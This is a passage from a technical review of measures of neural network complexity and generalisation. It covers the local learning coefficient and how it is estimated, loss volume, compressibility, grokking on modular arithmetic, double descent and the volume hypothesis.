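Other losses follow the same rule once a change of variables has turned them into a product of powers. If the loss is a product of factors uⱼ^(2kⱼ) and the volume element contains factors uⱼ^(hⱼ), λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of variables that reach it. For w₁²w₂², both variables give ½. For w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and the area element into |u| du dv, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. A 1964 theorem by Hironaka guarantees that a suitable change of variables exists for any analytic loss, meaning one that equals its power series near each point. ReLU networks do not strictly meet this condition because each unit has a kink.

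### What the exponent does and does not depend on

A smooth, invertible change of variables multiplies volumes near w* by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can change c but not λ. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network therefore leaves the LLC unchanged, so the LLC passes the test that Dinh and colleagues set for sharpness. Lau and colleagues point out that the volume at any fixed ε is not invariant in this way.

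The LLC does depend on the model's architecture. They illustrate this with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1,

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ a random lookup table. If f₁ is the correct function, the squared error near w = 1 grows as (1 − w)², so λ = ½. If f₂ is correct, the error near w = 0 grows as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. The lookup table has the lower LLC, although by any ordinary standard it is more complex. A low LLC means that a function is easy for this particular model to represent. Whether such functions also generalise depends on the architecture, which is the dependence on a description language that Sterkenburg and colleagues object to.

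Comparisons of estimated LLCs between architectures are unreliable. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) mentions a sinusoidal regression test in which a wide ReLU network that memorised the data had a lower estimated LLC than a linear model that generalised.

The local learning coefficient is also defined in terms of the expected loss, and an overfitted network may not be near a minimum of that loss. In practice, researchers use the training loss instead. The resulting estimate describes how tightly the training data constrain the weights, and linking it to performance on new data requires separate evidence.

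### Free energy and the choice between two fits

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It starts with a prior distribution φ over all weights and gives more probability to those that fit the data. After n examples, the weight it gives to a region B of parameter space is proportional to

Z = ∫_B exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where Lₙ is the average loss on the examples. The free energy of the region is −log Z, so the learner prefers regions with low free energy. Near a minimum w*, it is approximately

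F ≈ n · Lₙ(w*) + λ · log n.

The second term comes from the volume. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute little to the integral, because the exponential is close to zero for them. The remaining weights fill a volume of about V(1/n). When m = 1, this volume is proportional to n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant.

Suppose two solutions fit the data equally well, one with λ = 10 and the other with λ = 12. Ignoring smaller terms, the learner favours the first by a factor of n², which is a million for 1,000 examples and a hundred million for 10,000. As the data grow, the learner becomes more likely to choose the solution with the lower LLC.

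If the fits differ, the preference can reverse as the number of examples n grows. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 2, and a complex one has λ = 12 but a loss lower by 0.01 nats per example. The complex solution reduces the total loss by 0.01n nats but adds 10 log n nats to the complexity penalty. With few examples, the added penalty is larger, so the learner favours the simple solution. Above about 9,100 examples, the reduction in loss is larger, so the learner favours the complex one. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes such switches as phase transitions.

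When n is large, a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the minimum by about λ/n, so the LLC also determines how well the learner generalises. If λ is far below N/2, this excess is much smaller than one would expect from the parameter count, which is one attraction of the theory for overparameterised networks.

These results concern Bayesian learning as the sample grows, whereas gradient descent moves a single set of weights through parameter space while the dataset stays the same. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to rank solutions, but treats when training moves between them as a matter of the optimiser's dynamics. Noisy SGD can sometimes approximate Bayesian sampling, so there is reason to expect some connection between the Bayesian results and SGD. Lau and colleagues suspect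 that SGD also favours a low LLC, but acknowledge that only the Bayesian case has a rigorous proof.

### Estimating the LLC with noisy gradients

Measuring V(ε) directly at several tolerances is impractical in a large network. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around w* and record how far the loss rises on average. They draw weights with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − ½γ ‖w − w*‖²),

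and estimate the LLC as

λ̂ = nβ · [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)].

The number β acts as an inverse temperature, so a lower value lets the weights move further. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n. The γ term pulls the weights back towards w* to keep them from drifting to another solution.

A quadratic loss shows why this gives the exponent. Ignoring γ, the weights spread out along a direction with curvature h until the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ). This value doesn't depend on h, because the weights move less along steeper directions, which cancels the effect of the steepness. Each direction therefore adds ½ to λ̂, and N directions add N/2. A direction with no effect on the loss adds nothing, and one in which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance adds ¼.

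Researchers draw the weights using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step resembles a step of SGD, with the pull towards w* and Gaussian noise added. If the steps are too small or too few, the weights do not spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make it diverge. The estimate can also be negative if the weights find a region with a lower loss than w*. The choice of γ is a compromise because, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains, the sampled region has to be large enough to capture the minimum but small enough to exclude its neighbours.

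The method works well on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices and have no nonlinearities. Aoyagi published exact learning coefficients for them in 2024, and Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched these values for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Lakkapragada's estimates for two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs and outputs also followed the theoretical curve but were 11% to 13% too low.

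He found a larger discrepancy in polynomial regression, where each coefficient should add ½ to the LLC but the estimates were lower. This is probably because high powers of a number below 1 are tiny (0.5¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁻³⁰), so the sampler treats their coefficients as having no effect. He suggests instead that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different coefficients give the same function, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval.

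A similar problem probably affects large networks. Urdshals and colleagues report LLCs in the hundreds for language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and call such values unrealistic. The recommended β made their estimates unstable, so they used nβ = 30 with γ = 300. On a quadratic loss, a direction of curvature h then adds

½ · 30h / (30h + 300)

instead of ½. This comes to 0.25 for a curvature of 10 and only 0.005 for a curvature of 0.1, so shallow directions hardly count. With these settings, the estimate depends on curvature as well as on the exponent, and so loses some of the protection against rescaling that the definition provides. Their sampling runs were also short, at 100 to 200 steps, although a single estimate for the largest model still took three and a half hours on one of Nvidia's H200 processors.

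### Image networks trained with different settings

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, batch size or momentum one at a time, with five random seeds per setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy. The estimate therefore ranked the groups correctly by test accuracy, which the training loss could not do because it reached zero for most networks. Stronger weight decay also lowered the LLC.

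However, Andriushchenko and colleagues argued that these settings all affect the noise in SGD, so the four successful comparisons may count as only one piece of evidence. The estimator is also closely related to average-case sharpness, since both measure how much the loss rises when the weights move at random. Lau and colleagues note the resemblance. The experiment does not show whether the LLC would rank networks correctly where sharpness fails, for instance when augmentation varies.

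### The LLC during the training of transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracks the estimated LLC during the training of small transformers on either language modelling or in-context linear regression, in which the network has to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. The paper uses changes in the LLC to divide training into stages, and compares these with the appearance of new abilities and internal structures.

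The LLC mostly rose as the loss fell, but in some stages both fell. A network can therefore fit its data better while becoming simpler by this measure. Free energy does not directly explain these changes, because the dataset did not grow during training and the network was not a Bayesian learner.

The LLC rises more regularly in larger language models. Urdshals and colleagues estimated it for nine Pythia models at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. It rose smoothly in the models with at least 160 million parameters and less smoothly in the three smaller ones. This agrees with the fall in local volume that Scherlis and Belrose measured in Pythia 31M. In both studies, the models were still learning from a very large body of text, so neither the rising LLC nor the falling volume is a sign of overfitting.

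### Compressibility as an independent check

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues compared their estimates with how far they could compress the models. The connection comes from description length. They prove that a suitable code can transmit n examples with an excess length, compared with a code based on the true distribution, of

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

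plus a bounded term. The code gives shorter names to distributions that fill more of parameter space. In an ordinary model, each parameter costs ½ log n, the price of specifying it to a precision of about 1/√n. In a singular model, the total can be much lower.

They then rounded every weight of each model to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, and found the smallest number of values for which the loss rose by no more than 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more values. Over a wide range of checkpoints the relationship was close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98, although the fits leave out some points. Results for other kinds of compression were less clear:

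- **Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones:** models with a higher LLC were mostly harder to compress, but the trend levelled off late in the training of the largest model.
- **Adding noise in proportion to each weight:** models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less noise.
- **Adding the same amount of noise to every weight:** there was no simple relationship, perhaps because the size of the weights changes during training.
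- **Removing attention heads:** the loss changed too erratically for a comparison.

The straight line is weaker evidence than its R² suggests. Both quantities rise during training, and plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. Any two measures that rise steadily with training would correlate. A stronger test would compare models that are at the same stage of training but differ in compressibility for another reason.

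The sizes do not match either. Urdshals and colleagues' formula predicts about (λ/N) · log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. With an LLC of λ = 500, N = 31 million parameters and a tolerance of ε = 0.5, this gives 0.00002 bits per weight, whereas a weight with only two possible values takes one bit. The formula applies only to small tolerances, and simple rounding is far from the best possible code. Even so, the LLC estimates are best treated as relative values for comparing checkpoints of one model, as Urdshals and colleagues do.

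### An exponent and a size

Local volume is the size of the low-loss region around a network at a chosen tolerance, and the LLC, λ, is the exponent that describes how quickly that size changes with the tolerance. Two networks can have the same LLC and very different volumes. For example, multiplying the loss w₁² + w₂² by 100 divides the area of the low-loss region by 100 at every tolerance but leaves λ at 1.

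The two measures can also rank networks in opposite orders. The loss 0.0001 × (w₁² + w₂²) has λ = 1, so by the LLC it is more complex than w₁²w₂², which has λ = ½. But at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ its area is 3.14, compared with 0.22 for w₁²w₂². The areas are about equal at 10⁻⁶, and w₁²w₂² has the larger area only at tolerances below that. A real network has a finite dataset and weights of finite precision, so the LLC's ranking may match the ranking by volume only at tolerances too small to matter in practice.

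Scherlis and Belrose prefer volume partly for this reason. They want to compare networks at a tolerance of their choice, including networks far from any minimum of the loss, where the KL divergence from the anchor is still lowest at the anchor itself. Their method also needs only a few random directions, while SGLD may need many passes through the data before it settles. An advantage of the LLC is that its definition doesn't depend on the units of the weights or on a prior.

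### Why the KL volume has the full slope

Scherlis and Belrose's measurements should still give the exponent, which is the slope of log volume against log ε. For Pythia 31M, the slope was consistent with N/2, or about 15 million. They found a similar result for their ConvNeXt network at thresholds between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. In singular learning theory, N/2 is the upper limit, and LLC studies find far lower values.

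They suggest two reasons. The KL cost may have fewer flat directions than the training loss, because it rises with any change in the outputs, even one that leaves the loss the same. Or the Gaussian measure may be responsible, because it limits how much a flat direction can contribute. They propose testing this by removing the Gaussian from the volume calculation and adding a quadratic term to the cost instead.

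Neither reason seems sufficient. Some changes to the weights, such as rescaling ReLU layers, do not alter the outputs, so the KL cost is as flat in those directions as the loss. A Gaussian measure gives a flat direction a finite width, but that width stays the same as ε shrinks, so the direction still adds nothing to the slope. Lau and colleagues note that a prior does not affect the exponent as long as it is positive at w*. The proposed test would also be hard to interpret, because a quadratic term centred on the anchor curves every direction, which produces a slope of N/2 by itself.

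The estimator may be the cause. In a network with 1,000 weights, 500 of which have no effect, and a quadratic cost in the others, the true exponent is 250. But a random direction almost certainly has a substantial component along the 500 weights that matter, so the distance to the boundary shrinks as √ε in practically every sampled direction. The estimator raises this distance to the power 1,000, which gives an exponent of 500, or N/2. Scaling the weights individually with Adam's second moments does not change this, because the distance along each sampled line still shrinks as √ε.

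If this is right, the slope shows that the loss is roughly quadratic along random lines but gives no information about the number of flat directions. Deep linear networks would provide a direct test because their exact exponents are known.

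## Grokking: generalisation that arrives after overfitting

In grokking, a single training run passes from severe overfitting to near-perfect generalisation while its training loss hardly changes. Grokking is a hard test for any measure of complexity, because the data and the architecture stay the same throughout. If simpler networks generalise better, a measure of complexity should fall as test accuracy rises. Compressed size and the estimated LLC both fall, but volume also falls, although it should rise if the network is becoming simpler.

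### Modular addition

The standard task, which Power and colleagues introduced in 2022, is modular arithmetic. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 = 37. There are 113², or 12,769, possible sums. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues trained small transformers on 20% of them, about 2,550 sums, and tested them on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

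The network soon answers every training sum correctly but does badly on the test sums, so it has memorised its training data. Many training steps later, its test accuracy climbs to 100%.

The solution that generalises represents the numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and because a full turn leads back to the start, sums wrap around as modular arithmetic requires. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, tracked how this circle formed in a 48-layer transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 97. After 1,000 steps, when the network had memorised the training set, its internal representations of the 97 numbers formed a disordered cloud. By the end of training they formed a ring.

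A much simpler model shows how such a delay can arise. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026), each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one weak feature equal to εy, and many nuisance features that have nothing to do with the label. The prediction is θy plus a weighted sum of the nuisance features, where θ is the strength with which the model uses the weak feature. The nuisance weights quickly adjust to fit the training labels, while θ grows over a time proportional to 1/ε. With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, the length of the nuisance weight vector is about 3(1 − θ) during the slow phase. Test accuracy is then

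Φ(θ / 3(1 − θ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 63% at θ = 0.5 and reaches 95% only at θ = 0.83.

In this model, grokking occurs without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents it. Sharpness barely changes as the model goes from not using the weak feature to relying on it. By the model's formulas, the trace of the Hessian stays at about 360, and with ε = 0.01 it rises by only 0.02.

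### Compressing a network as it learns

DeMoss and colleagues measure a network's complexity by how small a file it can be compressed into. The Kolmogorov complexity of a network is the length of the shortest program that outputs its weights. Nobody can compute this length, but the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit.

Compressing the raw weights reveals very little. The file stays almost the same size during training, because most of the digits in the weights are noise left over from the random initialisation and from SGD. The method therefore removes as much detail as it can before compressing:

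1. Split each weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns (its singular value decomposition) and keep the strongest ones, up to a fraction τ of the total strength.
2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a step Δ.
3. Check that the training loss is within ε = 1 of the original network's loss, and reject the result if it is not.
4. Compress the numbers with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and record the size.
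5. Repeat with other values of τ and Δ, which an automatic search proposes, and keep the smallest file.

The first step can reduce the storage needed. A 128 by 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but each pattern takes only about 128 + 512 = 640 numbers to store, so if ten patterns are enough, about 6,400 numbers can replace the matrix. The whole procedure compresses networks 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches.

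A tolerance of 1 is loose. Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73 nats, and a loss of 1 means giving the correct answer a probability of about 37%. The measure therefore describes a rough copy of the network. However, when DeMoss and colleagues varied the tolerance, the complexity curves kept the same overall shape.

In networks trained with the paper's own form of regularisation, complexity rose as the network memorised the training examples, peaked, and then fell as test accuracy rose. Networks trained without regularisation stayed at high complexity and never generalised. The contrast is clearest for addition and multiplication, because the unregularised networks for subtraction and division collapsed during memorisation.

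Part of this fall may come from the training method. The regularisation combines weight decay, random noise added to the weights, and a penalty on the spectral entropy of each weight matrix,

H = −Σ σᵢ log σᵢ,

where σᵢ is the share of the total strength that belongs to pattern i. The exponential of H is an effective number of patterns: four equally strong patterns give 4, and a single dominant one gives about 1. Training thus penalises the same quantity that the compression exploits. But the penalty also applied while complexity was rising, so it does not by itself explain why the fall coincided with generalisation.

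DeMoss and colleagues used the file sizes of the compressed networks to bound test loss, but the networks were still too large and every bound was vacuous. A useful bound is hard to get on such a small dataset, since the answers to 2,550 sums take only about 17,400 bits to write out.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues found a similar fall with a different measure. They sorted the weights of each layer into four equal groups by value, replaced each weight with the number of its group, and cut the resulting table into blocks of four by four. A block adds little to the measure's total if short random programs often produce it, and repeats of a block add little more. The total stayed high while the network memorised, dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and was lowest at the end. Shrinking every weight in a layer by the same factor leaves the groups unchanged, so such shrinking cannot explain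 the drop.

This calculation does not require the network to work with four-valued weights, so it measures how regular the weights are, not the length of a usable description. Removing parts of the network gives better evidence that it simplified. After the network had generalised, bypassing the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 hardly affected its accuracy, while bypassing those in the early or late layers made accuracy collapse.

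### The LLC of a memorising and a generalising network

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, chose a network simple enough for exact formulas. It has one hidden layer, each hidden unit squares its input, and the loss is the squared error. For addition modulo p, the LLC of a network that has learned useful features is

λ = ½ · K_eff · (3p − 1),

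where K_eff is the number of hidden units that contribute to the output.

The formula follows from counting weights. With p = 53, each hidden unit has 106 input weights, one for each possible value of each of the two numbers, and 53 output weights, so 159 in total. Multiplying the input weights by α and dividing the output weights by α² leaves the function unchanged, so one of the 159 directions has no effect. Each of the other 158 adds ½ to λ, so each contributing unit adds 79, and a network with 1,024 of them has λ = 80,896.

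For the memorising network, the theory assumes that the input weights keep their random initial values and only the output weights learn. Its LLC then lies between

½p(2p − 1) and ½pK,

where K is the total number of hidden units. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the range is from about 2,783 to 27,136.

These formulas do not show that the generalising network is simpler. Its LLC is certain to be lower than the memorising network's only if it uses at most 35 hidden units, and is certain to be higher if it uses more than 343. Cullen and colleagues also found that the estimated LLC at the end of training grew in proportion to network width, although networks of every width generalised, which suggests that wide networks use many of their units. The comparison is also uneven because the memorising network's count leaves out the input weights, which are held fixed.

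Cullen and colleagues found evidence of a fall in complexity by estimating the LLC at successive checkpoints during training, using only the training data. The estimates closely followed the validation loss, including its fall when the network began to generalise. They found the same pattern with other values of p, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay.

Cullen and colleagues also measured the severity of the delay as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run. Higher learning rates reduced both this gap and the peak of the LLC curve. This fits the idea that training with large steps avoids more complex solutions, although they call the connection interpretive. High learning rates also tend to produce flatter networks, and the LLC estimator is sensitive to curvature as well as to the exponent, so the lower peak may partly reflect lower curvature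 rather than a smaller exponent.

The size of the estimates means little. Changing only the sampler's settings changed the estimate for the same network by orders of magnitude, so Cullen and colleagues kept the settings fixed and relied on comparisons. Their estimate is 30 times the average rise in loss as the sampler moves the weights. For the estimate to reach the theoretical value of 80,896, the loss would have to rise by about 2,700 on average, but a network that outputs zero for every sum has a squared error of at most 1 per example. The sampler therefore cannot get close to the exact value for a wide network without leaving the trained solution.

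### Volume falls as test accuracy rises

Fan and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic, also with a single hidden layer, and found that loss volume shrank between epochs 500 and 5,000 while test accuracy rose. The effect was strongest when the networks trained on about a third of the data, the amount at which grokking occurred. Volume fell steadily from early in training, including the long period when test accuracy did not move, with no sudden change when accuracy began to climb.

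The steady fall in volume fits better with earlier evidence, cited by Fan and colleagues, that networks build the general solution gradually during the plateau and later discard what they had memorised. It counts against another natural explanation of grokking, that parameter space contains many small regions where the network memorises and a few large ones where it generalises. Under that explanation, training would probably reach a small region first and wander until it found a large one, which it would rarely leave, so volume should rise when the network generalises.

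The result also weakens the case for using volume to choose between networks. Comparisons of volume are most reliable among networks with the same training data and a similar training loss. The checkpoints in this experiment meet both conditions, yet the one with the largest volume is overfitted.

### Why the measures disagree

The studies differ in their networks and in how far they disturb the weights, as well as in what they measure.

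| Measure | Network | Scale of the measurement | Change as the network generalised | Generalising network is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed size (DeMoss and colleagues) | Transformers with one or two layers, modulo 113 | Loss may change by up to 1 | Fell | Simpler |
| Regularity of blocks of weights (Zhang, Shen and colleagues) | 48-layer transformer, modulo 97 | No limit on the loss | Fell | Simpler |
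| Estimated LLC (Cullen and colleagues) | One hidden layer, modulo 53 | Set by the sampler | Fell | Simpler |
| Loss volume (Fan and colleagues) | One hidden layer, modulo 97 | Loss below 0.01 | Fell | More complex |

Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network is sharp but simple, and cite the compression results in support. They did not test this, but it is plausible given how compression works. A matrix with 65,536 entries can be described with 6,400 numbers if it is made of ten patterns. Its volume still depends on how far all 65,536 entries can move, and a random change to every entry destroys the patterns. A network can therefore have both a short description and a small volume.

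DeMoss and colleagues found support for this when they repeated their measurements with rounding alone, without splitting the matrices into patterns. Rounding depends on how precisely each weight has to be set, so this measurement is closer to volume. The files were about twice as large, and in networks trained with ordinary weight decay, the rise and fall was no longer clear for addition and subtraction. At least some of the simplification therefore lies in relationships between weights rather than in the precision of individual weights.

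This explanation doesn't cover the LLC, which is itself defined by volume.

Volume at a fixed tolerance and the rate at which volume shrinks as the tolerance is reduced can rank two networks in opposite orders, so the volume and LLC results could both be correct. But the LLC estimates come from a sampler that moves the weights a finite distance, not from vanishingly small tolerances, and they depend heavily on how tightly the sampler holds the weights to the anchor. The volume and LLC results are therefore measurements at two finite and quite different scales.

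The threshold for volume may also be too high on this task. Fan and colleagues lowered it from 0.1 to 0.01 for arithmetic because the losses are much smaller there. If the loss is a squared error averaged over the 97 outputs, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1/97, or about 0.0103. A threshold of 0.01 would then admit networks that had learned almost nothing. This is less worrying because their main trends held when they reduced the thresholds tenfold. DeMoss and colleagues also varied their tolerance and found the same pattern. Both studies therefore checked their own scale to some extent, but neither check compares volume with the LLC at the same scale.

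Random directions miss the long, flat parts of a neighbourhood, so an uncorrected volume estimate depends mainly on the steepest directions. This error alone could reverse the result. For example, two networks might each have 1,000 weights and a quadratic loss, where the memorising network uses every weight moderately and the generalising network relies heavily on 100 weights and leaves the others almost free.

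| | Memorising network | Generalising network |
|---|---|---|
| Curvatures | 1 in all 1,000 directions | 100 in 100 directions, 0.001 in 900 |
| Volume estimated from random directions | Reference | Smaller by 500 orders of magnitude |
| True volume | Reference | Larger by 1,250 orders of magnitude |
| LLC estimate with the settings of Cullen and colleagues | 429 | 53 |

In this example, the true volume rises, but the estimated volume and the estimated LLC both fall, as they do in the experiments. Applying Scherlis and Belrose's correction, which samples the flat directions more often, to the same checkpoints would be a direct test.

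Weight decay shrinks weights over a long run, which can affect every measure. Smaller weights span fewer rounding steps, so they make smaller files. They also change the curvature, and with it the volume and the estimated LLC, although a rescaling that leaves the function unchanged does not affect the exact LLC. Zhang, Shen and colleagues address this for their own measure by grouping the weights. Scaling the random directions to the size of the weights made a large difference to the measured volume on MNIST, so it could also affect the trend in the arithmetic networks.

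The results may disagree because they come from different networks and losses. The transformers might simplify in a way that small networks do not. But depth cannot explain why the LLC and volume results disagree, because both come from networks with one hidden layer. The modulus, loss threshold and training settings still differ between those two.

None of these studies measured compressed size, the LLC and volume on the same checkpoints. Doing so would remove differences in architecture, loss and training from the comparison. Cullen and colleagues' network with 1,024 hidden units has about 163,000 weights, fewer than the MNIST networks whose volume Fan and colleagues estimated, so its volume could probably be estimated too.

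## Why overparameterised networks generalise: volume or gradient descent

A network that groks first reaches a bad fit of its training data and later a good one. Most overparameterised networks reach a good fit without this delay, although bad fits also exist, as the poisoned networks show. Researchers disagree about why most networks reach good fits. Some think good fits fill most of the parameter space that fits the data, so almost any search would find one. Others think gradient descent is itself biased towards good fits.

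### Double descent

In classical theory, test error first falls as a model grows, because the model can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In many models, however, test error peaks near the size at which they can just fit the training data exactly, then falls again as they grow further. Belkin and colleagues named this double descent in 2019. Nakkiran and colleagues later found it in deep networks, and showed that a large network can also pass through such a peak during a single training run.

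Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n training examples, each with N independent Gaussian features of variance 1, and that the training targets contain noise of variance 1. If several sets of weights fit the data exactly, take the one with the smallest length. On average, fitting the noise then adds the following to the squared test error:

N/(n − N − 1) if N < n − 1, and n/(N − n − 1) if N > n + 1.

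| Number of features (100 training examples) | Test error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |

With 100 features, only one set of weights fits all 100 examples, and those weights may have to be enormous to reproduce the noise. With 1,100 features, many sets fit, and the one with the smallest weights overall spreads the noise thinly across them. Noise then adds no more error than it does with ten features. The same formula shows that more data can make a model worse. With 102 features, going from 50 examples to 100 raises the added error from about 1 to 100. A well-chosen penalty on large weights can remove the peak.

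Even without noise, with 1,100 features and 100 examples, the smallest solution recovers on average only an eleventh of the squared length of the true weight vector. A larger model therefore does better overall only if its extra features carry useful information, or if the inputs vary mostly in a few directions that matter.

Double descent shows that more capacity does not always mean more overfitting. Beyond the peak, extra capacity adds more ways to fit the data, and test error depends on which one training finds. In this model, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm, because each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights and so never changes them in any other direction. Choosing a solution at random does much worse. Drawing each of the 1,100 weights from a Gaussian with variance 1/1,100 and keeping only draws that fit the data adds 0.91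 to the test error, because the weights vary randomly in the 1,000 directions that the data leave free.

### Two claims called the volume hypothesis

A random fit might generalise better in a neural network than in a linear model. One form of the volume hypothesis, used by Pakman and colleagues, says that weight settings that generalise well fill most of the volume of those with zero training error. The other form concerns which individual region training ends in. In Scherlis and Belrose's version, the relative volumes of different neighbourhoods are the main influence, apart from the loss, on which networks gradient descent produces.

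Regions that generalise can hold most of the total volume even if each one is smaller than the regions that do not. Suppose that a million regions of volume 1 generalise and a thousand regions of volume 100 do not. The regions that generalise then hold 91% of the total volume, so a random fit will probably generalise. The same is true of a training method that picks regions exactly in proportion to their volume, but a method with a much stronger preference for large regions would usually end in one that does not generalise.

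The measurements around clean and poisoned networks compare the volumes of individual regions, not total volumes. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018) examined which solutions training favours by comparing their entropy, the logarithm of volume. In a simple image classifier and a linear network, SGD found minima with higher entropy than gradient descent did, either without noise or with noise of equal strength in every direction. At the same training error, the higher-entropy solutions also had lower test error. Fan and colleagues accept that gradient descent has further biases towards good solutions, but interpret earlier experiments as showing that volume explains much of generalisation without those biases.

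### Why random parameters favour simple functions

The usual explanation for the claim about total volume starts from the parameter–function map, which *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) defines as the map from each parameter setting to the function the network computes with it. Some functions correspond to far more parameter settings than others.

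A single unit is enough to show this. It has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. There are 16 possible binary functions of two such inputs. In this example, w₁, w₂ and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1.

- With probability ½, one of the three numbers is larger in size than the other two together. The output is then constant, or copies or reverses one input. Each of these six functions has probability 1/12.
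- Otherwise the output depends on both inputs in the manner of "and" or "or". There are eight such functions, each with probability 1/16.
- The remaining two functions, which test whether the inputs are equal or different, never occur.

In larger networks, functions' probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude. Pakman and colleagues summarise evidence that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with the length of its description. A random network that fits the training data is therefore likely to compute one of the simpler functions that fit, and will generalise if the true function is also simple.

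Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD behaves much like Bayesian inference with this distribution over functions as its prior, and that the preference for simple functions therefore comes mostly from the architecture. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation behind this argument requires infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues later weakened this preference by moving networks towards a "chaotic" regime, and the networks generalised worse. This is stronger support than a correlation because they changed the preference itself.

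Pakman and colleagues think that simplicity bias explains generalisation and that volume is a consequence of it. Whether a network generalises depends on the true function as well as on the training data, so saying that generalising networks fill most of the space nearly restates what needs explaining. The distribution over functions, by contrast, is fixed before anyone chooses a task. It can also be the wrong distribution for a task. For example, the single unit cannot compute whether its two inputs are equal, however many parameter settings are sampled.

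### How much data random guessing needs

The guess-and-check algorithm draws random weights until a network fits every training example. It is impractical, but it shows what a network would be like if volume alone selected it. Pakman and colleagues credit Berchenko (2024) and Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) with connecting the algorithm to learning theory.

Suppose that a random draw computes the true function with probability p. The true function fits any correctly labelled training set, so a draw fits the data with probability at least p. As in the counting argument behind PAC-Bayes bounds, a function with an error rate above e fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − e)ⁿ. Averaged over training sets, the chance that the first network to fit has an error rate above e is therefore at most

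(1 − e)ⁿ / p.

This becomes small once n is somewhat larger than ln(1/p)/e. For example, if p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and e is 10%, 700 examples bring the chance down to about 1%. The number of parameters is not in the formula, so it matters only if it changes p, and extra parameters can leave p unchanged. Finding the network could take about 10³⁰ guesses, but the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of that number.

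However, nobody knows p for a realistic task. The volumes that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for their CIFAR-10 networks correspond to at least 3 million bits, and with p = 2^(−3,000,000) the formula puts the number of images needed at about 20 million. The true p could be far larger, since those estimates are probably too low and each covers only one neighbourhood. Without knowing p, the only way to find out how well random fits generalise is by experiment.

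### Random guesses with a handful of examples

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran guess-and-check on small image tasks, drawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. They also tried pattern search, which makes trial changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss, without computing gradients. With few training examples, both methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalisation depends little on the choice of optimiser.

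Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced the result to poor starting weights for SGD. They used SGD to train 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 handwritten digits (0s and 7s). They found another 2,000 by guessing weights at random. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for guessing. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3%.

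Large starting weights make a ReLU network's output scores large. Once such a network classifies the training examples correctly, its loss is close to zero, so the gradients almost vanish and SGD nearly stops. The scale of the weights does not affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer by a positive number does not change the sign of the output.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check, which already fitted all the training examples. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. They conclude that the networks SGD reaches fill only a small part of the zero-training-error region, which contradicts the strong form of the claim about total volume. But the architecture also contributes much of the accuracy. Guessing labels would give 50%, a random network that fits 16 digits gets 82.8%, and SGD adds another 13.5 points.

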